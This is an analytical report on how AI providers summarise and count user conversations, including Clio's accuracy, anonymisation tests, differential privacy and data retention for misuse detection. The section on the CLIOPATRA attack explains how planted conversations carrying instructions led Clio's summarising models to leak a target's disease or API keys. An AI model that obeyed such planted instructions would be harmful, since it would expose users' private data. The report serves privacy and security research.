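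Because the sample had only 100 random conversations, the true accuracy of the summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests. The model tended to include any harmful requests, which may be why it did better on flagged conversations.

For the artificial conversations, the team wrote 20 broad topics, and Claude invented narrower subjects within them and wrote the chats. Clio summarised and clustered the chats as usual, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. These assignments were 94% accurate, far above the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy was lower on harmful topics, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because Claude was evasive when writing and summarising those chats, and partly because the topics overlapped.

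Real traffic is harder to sort by topic than the test chats, because Claude wrote each test chat around one subject, whereas Priya's conversation moved from a letter to her own health. The test also gave Clio the correct list of topics. When Anthropic let Clio create its own broad categories, most were sensible, but a significant fraction of the chats about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

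Counts of rare topics can also be far off even when accuracy is 94%. Suppose the 6% of misplaced conversations are spread evenly over the wrong topics. A topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic would then receive about 0.3% of all conversations by mistake, and would look four times as common as it is.

Across the 15 languages tested, accuracy on ordinary topics varied little, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. This is encouraging, but Claude's own Georgian is probably tidier than that of real users, who use slang, make typing errors and mix languages.

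Anthropic had a model score the privacy of the text at each stage, from 1 (least private) to 5 (most private), for a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, some with invented private details inserted, the scoring model was right 98% of the time. The 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% of summaries that scored 1 or 2, although Anthropic deliberately made the test examples hard. The scores are also a model's ratings of the text, not the result of trying to identify anyone.

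### How clusters mislead

The outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Anthropic's guidance to them on interpreting the clusters is much more cautious than you might expect from the 2024 accuracy figures.

A model will answer almost any question about a conversation, even if the conversation contains no answer. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Someone asks for book recommendations, and Claude concludes that they dislike running because they seem to prefer sitting still. A facet like "What did the assistant do wrong?" has the same problem. It has a true answer for Priya's conversation, but if the next user asked how to descale a kettle and got good instructions, Claude would still have to find a fault, perhaps that the assistant hadn't warned about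 hot water. If 200 conversations in 10,000 contained a real mistake, the output would show problems in all 10,000.

Anthropic recommends adding an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out relevant conversations. Either should help a lot, but Claude also tends to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked to describe harms.

Cluster descriptions can also be harsher than most of the conversations deserve. In Clio's prompts to the model, clusters describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", which makes sense for a safety team that would rather check a false lead than miss a real one. But ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy". Priya's conversation could therefore end up in a cluster about unqualified legal advice even if Claude was right about the sick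 pay.

The 2024 accuracy figures came from facets about topics, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite them for facets about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Tests of such judgements have given weaker results. In *Who's in Charge?*, the study of weakened judgement among Claude users, two Claude models rated 50 conversations on seven scales from none to severe. They chose the same rating as a human about 75% of the time, and were within one level more than 90% of the time. The team included extra conversations that a model had rated severe, so the error rates in ordinary traffic may be different. Only one human rated the conversations, so it is unclear how often a second human would have agreed.

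The wording of a facet can also distort the results. A question like "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" assumes that the person wants guidance, so a request to translate a menu may be described as "language guidance". Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

Even with a well-written question, the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Claude might describe one letter as "managing staff absence" and a nearly identical one as "drafting workplace correspondence", and k-means could then put them in different clusters. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. If the "job applications" cluster grows from 12,000 conversations in March to 15,000 in April, more people may be looking for work, or the April cluster may include some CV editing that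 was in a different cluster in March. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

### Errors that nobody can look up

A researcher who saw a surprising category would normally read 50 of its conversations. On reading the kettle instructions, they would quickly realise that the problem was their question. Clio's privacy rules prevent researchers from reading the conversations, and a misleading cluster has a title just as fluent and a count just as precise as a sound one.

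A larger sample makes the count more precise, but it doesn't correct errors that Claude makes consistently. If 5% of a million conversations fall into a category, random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.04 percentage points. But if Claude exaggerates problems in every conversation, it will exaggerate them just as much in a million as in a thousand.

Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But because WildChat skews towards casual use, some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

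Researchers can sometimes check a classifier's labels without reading the conversations. In its research on expertise in Claude Code, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with automatic records of changes to files. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This suggests that the classifier rarely applies that label wrongly, but it doesn't show how many coding sessions the classifier misses.

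METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and compared its estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is useful for ranking tasks. But the correlation would be perfect even if Claude doubled every true time, and any estimate of hours saved would then be far too high. There is usually no such record for checking whether a user felt manipulated or received bad advice.

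### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations. An OpenAI tool first removed personal details. GPT-5-mini then sorted each message into predefined categories, such as whether it was related to work and which of 24 topics it concerned. It also classified whether the user was asking for information, wanted ChatGPT to do something, or was only expressing a thought or feeling.

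The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages for context. The message "10 more", for example, is meaningless without the user's previous request for activities to do with teenagers. Nobody on the research team read any messages, and their software was designed not to display them.

If Priya's request for a letter were the sampled message, it would probably be labelled writing, work and doing. Her last message would probably be labelled health, non-work and asking. Because the message is picked at random, side topics can be counted, which Clio's single cluster per conversation doesn't allow. Fixed labels also reveal less, since a label like "Personal Writing or Communication" can't accidentally mention Tom the way a cluster description could.

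The study classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Only 4.2% were about computer programming. The team contrasts this with an earlier Anthropic study, in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations involved coding. Programmers' preference for Claude probably explains part of the gap, but the Anthropic figure also excludes conversations unrelated to work, so comparing the two numbers directly would overstate the difference between the products.

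Category definitions can matter as much. Chatterji and colleagues count a question about qualifying times for the Boston Marathon as "seeking information" and a request for a personal training plan as "practical guidance". Many questions about running would fall between the two. By June 2025, each percentage point of ChatGPT's consumer traffic was about 26 million messages a day, so a slightly different definition could easily put tens of millions of them in a different category.

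The team validated its categories by comparing the model's labels with human labels on WildChat. A commentary on the study, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that this check used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When people agree so little about satisfaction, there is hardly a correct answer for the model to match, so the study's figures on satisfaction deserve much less trust than its figures on topics. Anthropic's experience with WildChat also suggests that a classifier that works there may do worse on ordinary ChatGPT messages.

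The study also left out users who had opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions make little difference to a study of how people use ChatGPT at work, but they would remove many of the most important conversations from a study of misuse or of harm to teenagers.

OpenAI has kept some of these categories, which allows later comparisons that would be very difficult with clusters that change from one run to the next. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) breaks down use by country and reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows users of individual ChatGPT plans over time and finds that they come to use it more often and for a broader range of tasks.

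### Choosing between them

Clusters are better than a fixed list of topics for finding things that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI's list of 24 topics has no entry for search-engine spam, so the network that Clio found in 2024 would probably have been counted under "writing", and fake dating profiles might well have been counted under "games and role play". A fixed list can show that a category has grown, but not that something new has appeared inside it.

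Fixed categories are better once someone knows what to count. To find out whether Claude gave wrong advice about sick pay more often this month than last, Anthropic would need to use the same definition for both months. It would also need to label both months' conversations with the same model, which would mean relabelling the older ones if the model had changed.

The two methods work best in sequence. Clustering might show that thousands of small employers ask about sick leave. A researcher could then define that category, include "none of these" among the options, and have a classifier label a fresh sample. Clustering the conversations within the category could show what these employers want to know about sick leave. Anthropic's guidance recommends much the same approach, and its tool can already tally answers to multiple-choice facets.

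### Correcting the count

Even a good classifier produces a biased count, but researchers can correct the bias if they know how often the classifier is wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest makes daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample, and human experts check some of its labels. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies a correction only when the false alarm rate is no longer small compared with the measured prevalence, or when the model's labels differ too much from the human ones.

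Suppose a behaviour has a true prevalence of p, the classifier catches a share r of the real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of everything else. The measured prevalence, m, is then:

m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the true prevalence:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

If the classifier flags 0.19% of conversations, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the true prevalence is about 0.1%. Correcting for these error rates gives the right count even though just over half of the flags are wrong.

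The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. Suppose researchers estimate f by hand-checking 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10. The true value of f could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the behaviour's prevalence could be between about 0.01% and 0.16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate this range and how to choose hand-labelled examples to narrow it. For rare harms, researchers may still need tens of thousands of labels.

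Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms because they are scattered through the much larger unflagged group (*Who Is the Regression About?*, 2026). Pinterest's system reduces this problem by sampling risky items more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures.

Comparing groups requires measuring the classifier's error rates separately in each one. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that the usual correction assumes these rates are the same in every group. Suppose 30% of messages in each of two countries ask ChatGPT to do something, and the classifier wrongly counts 5% of the other messages in both. If it detects 95% of the real cases in one country's language but only 80% in the other's, it will produce estimates of 32% and 27.5%, which could be mistaken for a real difference in usage.

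### What would settle whether the counts can be trusted

The best check would use conversations from the provider's own traffic that users had agreed to share with researchers. The provider could ask a random group of users for permission after their conversations ended, so that the request couldn't change what they wrote. Several people would answer the same questions about each conversation as the model, without seeing its answers. The comparison would give error rates for each facet or category, which researchers could use to correct the counts for all traffic.

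People with embarrassing or criminal conversations would be more likely to refuse to share them. The provider could measure part of this bias by running the same classifier on the conversations of everyone it had asked, including those who refused, and comparing the totals. If 3% of all conversations concerned mental health but only 1% of the shared ones did, researchers could give the shared mental health conversations three times the weight. That would not help if the refused conversations were also harder to classify. Consent is also limited because Priya could agree to share a conversation about Tom's illness without Tom having any say.

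To test how well it counts rare behaviour, the provider could add artificial conversations to a real sample and see how far the count rose, which would not expose any real user. Repeating the whole process several times with small changes to the wording of the question would show how much the result depends on that wording.

Outsiders can already do a small part of this work, because Chatterji and colleagues published their model's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages and anyone can compare them with the text. Anthropic has published the clusters from its three outside studies, but nobody can check those against the conversations behind them. The AI Observatory, an independent project that Guo describes, could provide a broader comparison because it analyses real conversations on a public platform.

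A few thousand conversations from consenting users would probably be enough to check whether the published figures for topics are roughly right. To check figures for judgements, such as whether a user was satisfied, researchers would first have to write definitions that human readers could agree on.

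## Whether summaries of conversations protect the people in them

When Clio counts Priya's letter as one of 1,900 about sick leave, readers learn nothing about Priya or her receptionist, Tom. Researchers disagree about whether this protection holds for every cluster and whether it holds against someone trying to defeat it.

### Three tests of anonymity

Before publishing clusters from its 2026 research pilot, Anthropic wrote down the standard they had to meet. It took three tests from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The data must not isolate a record, so no combination of details may be unique to one person. Nobody should be able to link a person's data to information about them held elsewhere, or to infer anything specific and meaningful about a person from the data.

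Suppose a published cluster is titled "Write to dental receptionists in Hull about long-term sick leave". If only Priya's conversation fits, the title isolates a record. A former colleague who knows that Tom is off sick can link that record to him. If the description also mentions depression, the colleague can infer his diagnosis. But general findings are allowed. If a cluster shows that many people on sick leave worry about money, a reader may guess that Tom does too, but that guess relies on a general pattern rather than a record about him.

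Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need closer analysis. The protection has to work for everyone in the dataset. If even one person in 10,000 is easy to identify, the dataset still contains personal data. An attack that succeeds only 2% of the time can therefore matter a great deal.

Anthropic based its imagined attacker on the "motivated intruder" in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who searches the internet and public records and asks around. Examples include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to show that a method is weak. Organisations don't have to guard against purely hypothetical risks, but the ICO warns that an employee may recognise a colleague on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic,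 which is close to Tom's situation.

Anthropic also assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works. An attack can succeed without identifying one particular person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people would be a minor problem if they liked swimming, but a serious one if they wanted advice on leaving their partners.

### How 49 planted conversations expose the fiftieth

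A minimum cluster size, such as 50, is meant to prevent a reader from telling which of at least 50 people a detail came from. But suppose an intruder wrote 49 of the 50 conversations in a cluster and one other person wrote the last. When the cluster is published, the intruder can infer that someone else's conversation is in it, because 49 would have been too few to publish. Any detail in the description that the intruder didn't write must have come from that person.

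In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness in an attack on a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations that each mentioned the target's age, gender and one symptom, so that Clio would group them with the target's own. The planted conversations also contained instructions that led Clio's models to repeat the target's medical history in the cluster description. The attackers then searched the published descriptions for the details they knew and the name of a disease.

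They tested the attack on 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attackers had a list of 47 possible diseases. A Claude model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The most careful version of the attack gave an answer only when a published description matched the target:

| Models running Clio | Targets grouped with the planted chats | Targets for whom the attack gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
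|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The headline result comes from the Qwen version, where the attack extracts the medical history in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. The Claude results are a fairer guide to Anthropic's system, because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. But that version used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, to summarise the conversations, and a newer model might be less likely to follow the planted instructions.

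The attack also worked less often on larger datasets, where the planted conversations were less likely to be grouped with the target's. When the attackers knew five symptoms, they learned the disease of 26 in 100 targets from the Claude version with 1,000 conversations, 8 in 100 with 10,000, and 2 in 100 with 100,000. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations. But even with 100,000 conversations, the attackers could be confident about the two people whose disease they learned, and the European draft requires protection for everyone.

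Clio's other safeguards did little to stop the attack. Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to omit personal details, but it left the disease in 49% of its summaries and the gender in 53%, before any planted conversation had affected it. Across the four versions, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, often because they contained no names and because age and gender are common. The check treats each detail as harmless, but someone who knows the target can combine the details.

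The attack can also extract other kinds of secrets. In a test with 100 artificial coding conversations, Annamalai and colleagues extracted 56 API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid service. This test was easier than an attack on real traffic because each conversation included an explicit request for the key to appear unchanged.

Summaries can also leak without an attacker. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, put unique secret strings into 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they exposed strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Simple safeguards eliminated the measured leakage, but the test detected only exact copies and would miss, for example, a disease described in other words. Layered safeguards like Clio's therefore seem useful against accidental leaks, but much weaker against someone who can write part of the input.

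### What the Imperial audit tested

Anthropic had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London test the clusters from its pilot, and gave the team its description of the intruder and $1,000 of Claude credits. The team had two weeks to identify users or break the standard in some other way, and did neither.

It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project and the link identified none of them. A similar leak could be more serious if it revealed a company's internal tool. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, because many unrelated users would need to have the tool and the studies excluded business accounts.

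The audit is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anyone from those clusters. Anthropic's staff had already read every cluster and removed or redacted about 2–3% of them, so the auditors were testing the staff's work as well as Clio's. But the auditors worked only from the finished clusters and could not have planted conversations before the studies ran, so their failure to identify anyone provides little evidence about the CLIOPATRA attack.

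### Is planting practical?

Anthropic considered whether an intruder could plant conversations, and judged it possible but the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an intruder wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to get into a random sample, form a tight enough group and pass both automated and human review. Outside researchers don't run Clio themselves, and Anthropic tries out their questions on WildChat first.

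Random sampling is the strongest of these defences. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during a study and Clio samples 250,000, or one in 400. An intruder would need to plant about 19,600 conversations to get 49 of them into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. An attempt to expose one particular person will therefore nearly always fail, however many conversations the intruder plants.

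Annamalai and colleagues reply that volume is not a major obstacle. They point to Anthropic's reports of abuse by large networks of accounts. At the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign, an intruder could plant 19,600 one-message conversations in about ten minutes. They also argue that giving outside researchers access creates new potential attackers, since the researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. Human reviewers may not help much, because one version of the attack disguised the disease in a harmless-looking description.

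I find Anthropic's argument convincing for a large study of ordinary traffic, because planting more conversations doesn't make the target more likely to be sampled.

The argument is weaker for a small, specialised study. If Clio sampled one in five of the conversations in Welsh about cancer treatment, the target would have a 20% chance of being included, and the intruder would need to plant only about 245 conversations. Such cases will become more likely as more outside researchers ask narrower questions.

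Nobody has published a test of planting on Anthropic's live system. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic is defending its own product, while Kairouz works at Google, a competitor, and helped develop URANIA, the main formal alternative to Clio.

The two sides also propose different fixes. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases with the Imperial team's linking method. It also told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters for sensitive content. A higher minimum would help. If it were 1,000, an intruder would need 999 planted conversations in the sample, and a model that reads only 50 conversations from the cluster would see the target's 5% of the time. But this only makes the attack harder, and Annamalai and colleagues doubt that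 any such fix will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change what a provider publishes. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

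The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the extra conversation. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases that break the limit.

The 49 planted conversations show what ε means in practice. Clio never publishes the cluster without the target's conversation and always publishes it with that conversation, so its appearance gives the target away. A differentially private method adds a random number to the cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum of 50. With the standard choice of random number, the cluster's chances of appearing are:

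| ε | Target's conversation absent (49) | Target's conversation present (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At ε = 1, the second chance is 2.72 times the first (e¹), the most the formula allows. An intruder who sees the cluster has some evidence that the target is in it but can't be sure. At ε = 0.1, the cluster's appearance reveals almost nothing, and at ε = 5 it reveals nearly as much as Clio does. The random number is usually small, so it hardly affects a cluster of 1,900.

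This guarantee holds even if the intruder wrote every other conversation in the dataset, and it covers everything in the protected conversation, including Tom's illness. However, most systems protect each conversation rather than each person. If Priya has 30 conversations about her diagnosis, the limit for all of them together is 30 times ε. Even if ε is a respectable 1, the combined limit is 30, which is too high to give useful protection.

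### How URANIA summarises conversations

Random noise is easy to add to a count but cannot be added to a sentence in the same way. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by never giving conversations to the model that writes the published description.

URANIA starts much as Clio does, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into coordinates. It then finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and skips any cluster whose size, after noise is added, is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's title and description.

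A planted instruction might change which keywords the first model picks, but that model can still contribute only five words from the list. The model that writes the summary receives only keywords chosen from noisy counts, so it can't reveal a person's diagnosis in a sentence. Each noisy step uses part of the privacy budget, and the total ε is the sum of the amounts used.

Liu and colleagues measured the cost on a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio as correct and checked how many URANIA also found:

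| Total ε, including the keyword list | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest noisy setting to 300 at the strictest. This is a poor trade-off, since even ε = 5 gives a weak privacy guarantee. Much of the loss came from the noisy clustering, which put many centres where there were few or no conversations.

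The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system's title for the conversation mentioned Russian language support, while URANIA's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred URANIA's summaries 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because the judge gave both systems an average of less than 1.4 out of 5 in a separate test.

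The privacy benefit was harder to see in the original tests. Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the summaries whether a dataset contained one sensitive conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. The CLIOPATRA results suggest that this test was too weak to reveal Clio's problems.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA, using Claude models and a very loose ε of 25. The attackers answered correctly 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, they were correct 65% of the time with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Adding noise therefore helped even at settings too loose to guarantee much privacy, but calling a system differentially private means little unless its ε is also published.

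### Newer formal methods

Later work suggests that URANIA's losses are avoidable. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions that analysts want to answer, sorts conversations into categories and subcategories, and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1, the table gave correct answers to 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for URANIA's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed for this task and because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their answer key used a similar system of categories.

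Google has also used URANIA on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They still published about 800 clusters, including "Generating images of people in Brazil jerseys".

Random sampling probably accounts for much of that low figure, because an intruder can't know whether the target's conversation was in the sample. A method with ε = 1 applied to a random 2% of conversations has an ε of only about 0.034 for each conversation in the full set. The study shows that a provider can describe common uses under a strong formal guarantee. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues left out every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, so their study doesn't show whether the method can find rare misuse.

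### Rare events

A minimum cluster size hides the rarest misuse, which is often the most serious. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a minimum of 50 removes anything rarer than one in 5,000. At the rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, and counting one reply per conversation, such a sample would contain about 88 cases of calculator hacking and 12 of extremist content. Clio could report the calculator hacking but not the extremist content. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 1,000, Clio could report neither of these, nor the roughly 800 cases of fabricated facts in the sample.

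Formal methods have a similar problem with categories that nobody has listed in advance. If a single conversation could create a published category, the category's name would expose it. SHIP therefore publishes a newly discovered category only if its noisy count passes a threshold:

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹, which comes from the normal distribution, gives the number of σ needed to keep the chance of exposing a single conversation down to δ. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 49 conversations. If the same privacy budget has to cover five attributes at three levels of detail, the threshold rises to about 205.

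Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by having a model suggest categories that the data may have missed. That can restore "phishing" to the list, but not a kind of fraud nobody has thought of. When conversations passed through several topics, SHIP also lost the longer sequences, even if the individual topics were common. This is a serious weakness for detecting misuse, since a hacking campaign may consist of ordinary programming requests in an unusual order.

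Formal methods work better than suppression when someone already knows what to count. Suppose 10 conversations in a million ask for help with a particular poison. Suppressing counts below 50 would hide them completely. Using differential privacy with ε = 1, a provider could publish a noisy count that would fall between 7 and 13 about 97% of the time. The classifier's false alarms would cause much more error than the noise.

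Noise also prevents readers from working out a hidden number by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio hides the remaining category, but without noise, readers can still work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

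With either approach, a provider can't publish a useful description of ten conversations about poison without risking the exposure of the ten people who had them. A formal guarantee protects a poisoner as much as it protects Priya, so a provider that wants to stop the poisoner has to investigate outside the guarantee, as Anthropic does when it turns off Clio's minimums for safety work. Differential privacy covers only what the provider publishes, so it wouldn't protect Priya from the staff who do that work or from someone who steals the stored conversations.

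### A test of both approaches

A provider could choose between layered safeguards and formal guarantees by running both on the same conversations and letting outsiders attack the results. An independent body would recruit 300 volunteers to each tell the chatbot an invented secret, such as a disease or an unannounced product. The provider would mix these conversations with a large set from users who had agreed to take part.

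An attack team would know a few facts about each volunteer and the study's dates and question, and could plant as many conversations as its budget allowed. The provider would then produce one set of summaries with its usual safeguards, including human review, and another with a formal method at an ε fixed in advance, such as 1. The attackers would try to name the volunteers' secrets from each set, and their score would be how much they improved on guesses made without any summaries.

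All 300 conversations must be in the sample, or the result would mostly reflect which ones happened to be drawn. Even if the attackers extracted no secrets, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. The risk to a given person in a real study that sampled one conversation in 400 would then be at most about one in 40,000. The team should repeat the attack with different budgets, because a stalker might spend $1,000 and a hostile government $1 million.

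The same exercise could measure what each approach loses. The independent body would add artificial examples of several kinds of misuse, at rates of 10, 100 and 1,000 per million, and tell the analysts about only some of the kinds. The analysts would try to count the examples of those kinds and discover the other kinds from each set of summaries.

If the usual safeguards withstood every practical attack and revealed more misuse than the formal method, the provider would have little reason to accept the losses that noise causes. If the safeguards leaked secrets while the formal method found most of the same misuse, the provider should publish only under the formal guarantee. If the formal method missed most of that misuse, the provider could still publish noisy counts for a fixed list of harms and keep the search for new ones internal.

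## Whether catching misuse requires the provider to keep conversations

Nobody can search conversations for misuse after they have been deleted. This became a commercial problem in 2026 because many businesses had zero-retention contracts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that checking those businesses' requests one at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models. The two companies largely agree on which attacks such checks miss, but they disagreed about who should hold the records needed to find those attacks. By November their positions had become quite similar.

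### What a check without memory misses

Suppose someone has four separate conversations with a chatbot in one week. On Monday, they ask which day of the month most British firms pay their staff. On Tuesday, they ask for a polite note telling a payroll office about a new bank account. On Wednesday, they ask the chatbot to make the note sound like a busy sales manager wrote it. On Friday, they ask how long a bank has to recall a transfer. Any one of these requests could come from someone starting a new job, but together they look like preparation for stealing a sales manager's salary. Someone writing a staff course on payroll fraud might also make all four, so the pattern justifies a closer look but not a ban.

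A check without memory judges each request on its own. If each of an attacker's requests looks the same as an honest one, the check must treat them alike, however good it is. A system that can compare requests may still tell the attacker from honest users, because few honest users make all of those requests.

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is five times as likely as an honest user to make each of six kinds of request. Seeing one such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's to only about 0.05%. Seeing all six raises it to about 61%, because each one multiplies the odds by five (5^6 = 15,625). This assumes that honest users make each kind of request independently of the others, which would not be true of an honest user writing a fraud course.

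A provider can often check a whole chat without keeping it. A language model retains nothing between requests, so an application normally sends the earlier messages again with each new one, and a check on that single request can read them all. The check doesn't cover a separate conversation, another account, or the part of a long agent session that the software has already dropped to save space. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example that spans conversations, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

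Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. But it doesn't always have to remember the conversation:

| Pattern | The least a system could remember |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of variations on one forbidden prompt | The number of refusals per account, and how alike the prompts were |
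| Use of a stolen access key | The account's usual hours, locations and volume |
| Innocent-looking steps in separate conversations | A subject label for each request |
| An attack that nobody has described yet | The conversations themselves |

The last row gives the best reason to keep the text. If investigators learn of a new trick on the 20th of the month, they can search the previous weeks' conversations for it. Labels chosen on the 1st may not have recorded the detail they need. Storing only labels also carries a privacy risk, since an entry reading "asked about antidepressants, 14 May" is sensitive even without the original question.

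The argument doesn't establish a particular retention period either. An attacker trying hundreds of variations on a prompt may finish within an hour, so a day's records would be enough. An attacker who makes one request every ten days could spread six steps over 50 days, and a 30-day record would never contain them all. Anthropic argues only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". The technical claim therefore shows that someone must keep some information for a while, but not that the provider must keep the full text for a month.

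### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026. It covers what the company calls Mythos-class models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero-retention terms, which Anthropic says could turn on retention for the workspaces where they wanted the strongest models and keep zero retention elsewhere. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS says a request to Fable 5 returns an error if the customer's account allows no retention and the customer has no exemption.

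CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under those terms because storing proprietary data would have broken privacy rules. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. It still called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

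OpenAI declined to follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which compares a customer's interactions without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

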